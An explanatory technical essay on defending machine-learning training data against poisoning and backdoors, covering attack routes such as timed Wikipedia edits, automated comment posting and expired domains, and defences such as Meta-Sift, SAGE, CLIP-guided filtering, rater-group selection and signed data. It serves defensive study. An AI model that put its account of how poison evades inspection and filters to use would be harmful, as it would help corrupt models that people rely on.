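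A site can supply poison even if its owner is honest and never sells the site. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which can preserve a malicious edit that editors later revert. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, though this ignores bans and limits on editing. They propose capturing the articles in random order to make such edits harder to time, but note that this would protect less if the attacker used Sybil accounts to restore removed edits.

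An attacker can also post poison in the comment sections of sites it does not own. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to post on randomly chosen web pages would end up in training data. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Getting the same claim onto seven pages in the data would take only about 5,000. A quorum of websites would therefore have to exclude visitors' comments, or count everything one person posts as a single vote.

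## What can supplement or replace agreement?

Votes alone cannot show which of several consistent groups of sources is honest, but a defender can use checks of some of the samples to identify it. The usefulness of this approach depends on how many checks are needed and how often the checker is wrong. Other defences are based on signs of poisoning in the samples, regardless of their source.

### Choosing among groups of raters

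Steinhardt and colleagues designed their algorithm for cases where most raters may be dishonest. Honest raters roughly agree about which items are best, so if they make up a share α of all raters, they form one of at most 1/α groups of that size. The defender rates some randomly chosen items and picks the group that fits those ratings best.

Finding the groups is the harder part, because each rater sees only a few items and two raters may have none in common. The algorithm therefore fills in a complete table of raters and items, marking the items each rater would put in the top share β. It looks for the table that best fits the actual ratings while limiting the nuclear norm, which is small when the rows follow only a few patterns. It also caps the number of top items in each row, so a spammer can't gain influence by approving half of the items. The algorithm then scores each row against the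 defender's own ratings, averages the best-scoring share α of the rows, and uses that average to select items.

With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the truly best ones. If every item is either clean or poisoned, and there are enough clean ones to fill the selection, at most a share ε of it is poisoned. The number of ratings the defender must supply does not depend on the size of the dataset. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it grows as

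1 / (βε²).

If the defender wants to keep a tenth of the items (β = 0.1) and accepts 10% poison (ε = 0.1), this comes to about 1,000 ratings. For 1% poison it is 100,000, and for 0.1% it is ten million, or 200 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Each rater would have to do even more, because the number of ratings per rater grows as 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the fraction of raters who are honest. At 0.1% poison, with half the raters honest, that is 80 trillion ratings each.

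Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' figure is probably not optimal, but that the defender's is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. The minimum applies when the defender's own ratings are noisy, a problem the paper compares to estimating the bias of a coin. A defender who can recognise poison with certainty would do much better by examining 1,000 candidates directly.

A few checks can still be enough to identify the honest group if the groups differ a lot. In the earlier example with 40 honest sources and 40 attackers, only about one in ten of the samples that the attackers approve is clean. If an infallible checker examines five samples from each group's approved set and passes the group only if all five are clean, the attackers have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

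Attackers who agree with the honest sources on all but ten of 10,000 samples are harder to expose. A random check of 100 samples has a 90% chance of missing all ten. The defender could instead check the samples on which the groups disagree, or exclude them, since a base set doesn't have to include them. But if the attackers dispute every clean sample, excluding disputed samples would leave no clean samples to select.

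### The rule of three

Knowing which group is honest does not show how pure its selection is. To estimate that, the defender can check a random sample of what the group approves. If a share e of the approved samples is poisoned, n checks find no poison with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

e = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: after n checks without a find, the defender can be 95% confident that the contamination is below 3/n. It explains why certifying a limit of 5 in 100,000 takes nearly 60,000 checks.

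Those checks would certify a selection method that the defender could reuse. For a single base set, checking its 1,000 members is enough if the checker makes no mistakes.

### How much do inspectors miss?

Zeng and colleagues tested how well people detect poisoned images. They created 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. They recruited 48 professionals from three data-labeling companies and gave each version to three of them. Each person judged whether each image, shown with its label, was clean.

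The inspectors wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The next table shows how much poison they missed. Its last two columns are calculated from these error rates. One shows how much poison would remain in 1,000 images that passed inspection if 5% of the data were poisoned to begin with. The other adjusts the rule of three for missed poison.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison missed | Poisoned images among 1,000 accepted | Checks without a find needed to certify 5 in 100,000 |
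|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 5 | 65,000 |
| Label and features | 10 | 10.8% | 6 | 67,000 |
| Features only | 5 | over 86% | 47 | at least 430,000 |

A random selection of 1,000 images would contain 50 poisoned ones. Inspection removes about nine-tenths of the poison that involves a wrong label, but the five or six poisoned images left are still far too many for the more sensitive defences, since eight were enough to undo most of the benefit of I-BAU. Inspection is nearly useless against feature-only poison, where it does little better than random selection.

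Several inspectors would catch more poisoned images than one if their errors were independent. At the average error rates for attacks on both label and features, requiring three inspectors to accept each image would leave about 0.09 poisoned images in 1,000, and a set of 1,000 images would have a 92% chance of being clean. In practice, a trigger that is too faint for one person to see is probably too faint for the others. Against feature-only poison, even three independent inspectors would leave about 43 poisoned images in 1,000.

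At these error rates, certification would also raise almost 6,000 false alarms among 65,000 clean images, and someone with a better test would have to resolve each one. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with larger pictures, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

### Gold labels in the Dawid-Skene model

A defender can use trusted checks to improve the estimates of the sources' reliability, rather than to select samples directly. The simplest way is to anchor the Dawid-Skene model. In each E-step, the defender sets the probability of the correct answer to 1 for every item with a gold label, and the M-step counts those items as usual.

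Anchoring rules out the mirror solution, because reversed answers would contradict the gold labels. It is much weaker against colluding sources, since the likelihood gives a gold item no more weight than any other. Suppose the earlier example, with six honest sources and a coordinated trio, has 10,000 items, 100 of them with gold labels. The model can fit the trio's wrong answers on those 100 as rare mistakes, and the trio's answers still fit the full set of votes far better than the true answers do. Gold labels would have to cover more than a third of the items before the true answers fitted better.

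The same 100 gold labels are more useful for testing the sources. Each member of the trio would label about 50 of the items correctly and each honest source about 70, with a standard error of about five. The defender could then exclude the trio or fix every source's reliability at its measured accuracy, so that EM cannot change it.

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used gold labels in this way to build VGGSounder, a set of about 15,000 video clips whose labels record which of 309 kinds of sound or event can be seen or heard. Four experts labeled 417 clips and settled disagreements by majority vote. Crowd workers then labeled the clips in batches of 20, each of which included two of the experts' clips as a hidden test.

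If a worker's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on the test clips was below 25%, Zverev and colleagues rejected the whole batch and had it labeled again. They then merged the remaining answers with the Dawid-Skene method.

A threshold this low removes careless workers but would not stop an attacker who makes few errors. A source that is wrong on 1 item in 1,000 has a 66% chance of answering all 417 test questions correctly. If it can recognise the test questions, it will always pass.

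### Splitting the data by prediction loss

Zeng and colleagues' own selection method, Meta-Sift, needs neither sources nor trusted samples. It assumes that poisoning always makes samples differ from clean data in some way that a model can detect. A model trained only on clean samples should then make large errors on poisoned ones. The method looks for a subset B of the data that maximises

Σ L(θ_B, z) over all samples z outside B,

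where L is the model's loss on a sample and θ_B are the parameters of a model trained on B. It also requires B to contain at least half the data and the same number of samples from each class.

Testing every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift uses a small auxiliary network to give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. The main model trains on the weighted samples, and the auxiliary network then adjusts the weights to increase the loss on samples with low weights. All weights start near 1, and training stops after two passes through the data, so most samples keep a high weight.

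Meta-Sift runs the whole procedure five times. Each trained pair of networks scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, because predictions for clean images tend to stay the same after such changes. Meta-Sift then averages each image's five scores and takes the highest-scoring images from each class.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on 59 combinations of attack and image data, with three runs each. None of the 177 base sets, usually of 1,000 images each, contained a poisoned image. Five older automated methods often did no better than random selection, and in one test, one of them chose only poisoned images for the attacked class.

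By the rule of three, 0 contaminated sets in 177 runs means the chance of a contaminated set could be as high as 1.7%. Repeated runs on the same data are not fully independent, so it is safer to count only the 59 combinations, which raises the limit to about 5%. Meta-Sift therefore roughly meets the target of a 95% chance of an entirely clean set, at least for attacks like those tested.

The base sets Meta-Sift selected also worked when a defense used them. With one of these sets, I-BAU reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 10.65%, slightly lower than the 12.58% it reached with a clean set. With a random selection from the poisoned data, the attack still succeeded 96.55% of the time.

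Selecting more images increases the risk of including poisoned ones. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, Meta-Sift could select up to 5,170 images without including a poisoned one. On a traffic-sign dataset, it could select about 4,000 when the attacker had only changed labels, but about 2,000 under a clean-label attack.

**When poison is the majority.** Meta-Sift cannot tell clean data from poison when most of the data is poisoned. It still selected clean sets when 40% of the samples were poisoned, but at 50%, its sets contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as a random selection. Zeng and colleagues consider poisoning on this scale impractical, because an attacker would have to poison 200 million image-text pairs to reach half of CLIP's training data.

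This understates the risk, because the limit applies to each class separately. In eight of the twelve tests at 50%, only one class was half poisoned, and the method failed in those tests too. An attacker who can add samples only needs to outnumber the clean samples in a single class, which could be a rare class.

**When the attacker knows the method.** Zeng and colleagues also altered poisoned images in two ways to get them past Meta-Sift. Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 clean images every time. The result is convincing for BadNets, because the altered poison still worked in about 90% of cases. For the clean-label attack, the alterations reduced the success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so that test shows little about how Meta-Sift handles altered poison that still works.

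Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images instead of keeping the highest-ranked ones. The poisoned images came from clean-label attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the discarded images included 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned ones, compared with ten expected by chance. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they included an average of 3.3 of the 250 poisoned ones, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

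Meta-Sift was not designed to find poisoned images, and the images it ranked highest may still have been clean. But if its scores hardly distinguish poisoned images from clean ones at the bottom of the ranking, they may not do so at the top either.

### Learning from confirmed poison

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts with a very small set of samples that an expert has verified. For CIFAR-10 it contains 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other images, measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

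ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if this probability is at least one half. With two poisoned and 20 clean references, each poisoned one must then weigh on average at least ten times as much as each clean one.

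The next table shows results for the single-picture attacks. The last two columns are calculated from the number of poisoned images left in the data.

| Data | Poison found | Images removed | Chance that 1,000 random images are clean, before | Same chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 480 of 500 | 897 | 0.004% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 500 of 500 | 847 | 0.004% | 100% |
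| Tiny ImageNet | 126 of 250 | 187 | 8% | 29% |

In the best case, the remaining data could serve as a base set without further selection. In the other two, the defender would need a further step, such as keeping only the images with the lowest estimated probability of poison, which Han and colleagues did not test. SAGE was also less effective against clean-label backdoors, where attack success fell from around 90% or more to 13% for one attack and to between 27% and 46% for three others.

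SAGE requires far fewer verified samples than most defences, but someone may have to examine a lot of data to find the poisoned ones. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an infallible expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. At 0.00016%, the share that planted a backdoor in a large language model, the expert would have to examine more than a million samples. Ordinary inspectors cannot do this for clean-label poison. If 1% of the data were poisoned and inspectors made errors at the rates in Zeng and colleagues' study, only about 1 in 65 of the images they flagged would be poisoned.

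Han and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test what happens if a poisoned image is among the samples verified as clean, or if an attacker makes the poisoned samples unlike each other. The second possibility threatens the whole approach, because SAGE depends on the undetected poison resembling the known poison.

### Using CLIP as a second opinion

A public model trained on other data can also help identify bad samples. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to check whether each label suits its image. A high loss suggests a wrong label. This check cannot detect clean-label poison, so the method also trains a model on the suspect data for a few passes. That model tends to learn a trigger quickly, so an unusually low loss suggests a clean-label backdoor.

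The method ranks all samples by each loss. It treats a sample as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% of CLIP's losses nor the lowest 20% of the other model's, which keeps about 70% of the data. It then retrains the model on these samples and makes it unlearn the most suspicious ones. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of eleven backdoor attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. On three other datasets, the average was 1% or less.

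The clean part can also serve as a base set for other defences, with mixed results. When I-BAU used it instead of a truly clean 5% of the data, attack success fell from 30.3% to 6.2% for attacks that vary the trigger from image to image. For two attacks with a fixed trigger, attack success rose from 16.5% to 25.7%.

These experiments measure whether the attack still works, not how many poisoned samples remain in the clean part. Some probably remain if the attacker knows the method. In one such test, many poisoned images with faint triggers escaped detection. The final model was still safe, with attack success at or below 2.4%, but a more sensitive defence might fail with those images in its base set. All eleven attacks were backdoors, so the results don't cover the single-picture attacks that Han and colleagues used.

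The method depends on how well CLIP works on the images. It still worked when the researchers added noise that reduced CLIP's accuracy to 7.5% on a dataset with many classes. But on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP was only 13.4% accurate across ten classes, one attack still succeeded 100% of the time. A theorem in the paper limits how much poison the split can miss, but it assumes that poisoned and clean samples receive different scores and that the scoring models have not trained on the samples they score. The experiments do not meet the second condition.

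The defender must also trust CLIP. The version in these tests was trained on LAION-2B, a web collection in which an attacker could have controlled some images by buying expired domains. In three tests with a backdoored CLIP model, the method still removed the original backdoor and did not pass on CLIP's. The trigger was simple, and the model trained on the suspect data could also reveal it, so a subtler backdoor in CLIP might do more harm.

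### Training on many sources without a base set

A defender who only wants an accurate model may not need a base set. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a learner can approach the best possible accuracy as long as attackers control fewer than half the sources.

The method compares every pair of sources by finding the predictor whose error rates on the two differ most. It trusts a source if this difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources, and then trains on all the trusted sources together. Since most sources are honest, every trusted source must be close to at least one honest source. An attacker's data can pass this test only if it changes every predictor's error rate very little.

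Suppose there are N sources with m samples each, k of them are honest, and α is the share that attackers control. In common cases, the model's error exceeds the best possible error by an amount of the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m.

With ten sources of 5,000 samples each, three of them controlled by attackers, this is about 0.010 before constants. A single honest source would give 0.014, so an honest party gains by pooling data even when some other parties are malicious.

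If the learner merges all the samples without tracking their sources, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper proves that, for some data and some attack, the error then has more than a 5% chance of exceeding α/(8(1 − α)), which is 5.4% in this example, however many samples there are. Keeping the sources separate lets the error approach the optimum, but only if each source supplies more samples; adding more sources may not be enough.

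For a defender worried about backdoors, the theorem's main weakness is that it limits the model's average error only on ordinary inputs, which do not contain a trigger. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still have a backdoor. The theorem also assumes that all honest sources draw their samples from the same distribution, but websites on different subjects do not.

A small trusted dataset can replace the assumption of an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert give each source a weight according to its distance from such a dataset and make no assumption about how many sources are corrupt. They choose the weights w that minimise

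Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance of source i from the trusted data and mᵢ is its number of samples. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using as many samples as possible. When λ is very large, the method trains on everything equally. When λ is close to zero, it relies only on the closest source. As in Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm, a little trusted data takes over the job of the honest majority, but here the defender must have that data before starting.

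### Signed data

The signed hashes that Stokes, England and Kane proposed for training data would make some attacks on web data harder, because only someone with the publisher's private key can produce a valid signature. Someone who buys an expired domain does not automatically get the previous owner's key, so any pictures they replaced would fail the check. Keys can also help a defender count distinct parties, since a quorum of seven publishers whose identities the defender has verified would be much harder to fake than seven websites, which an attacker can register cheaply.

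The defender must still trust the publisher's data, since a dishonest publisher can sign poisoned data and an honest one may sign a page whose comments already contain poison.

Signatures could also reduce the work of careful inspection by letting defenders share the results. If an expert thoroughly examines 1,000 images and signs their hashes, every defender who trusts that expert can use the same base set. This would work best for common tasks, because the images have to match the data that each defender wants to protect.
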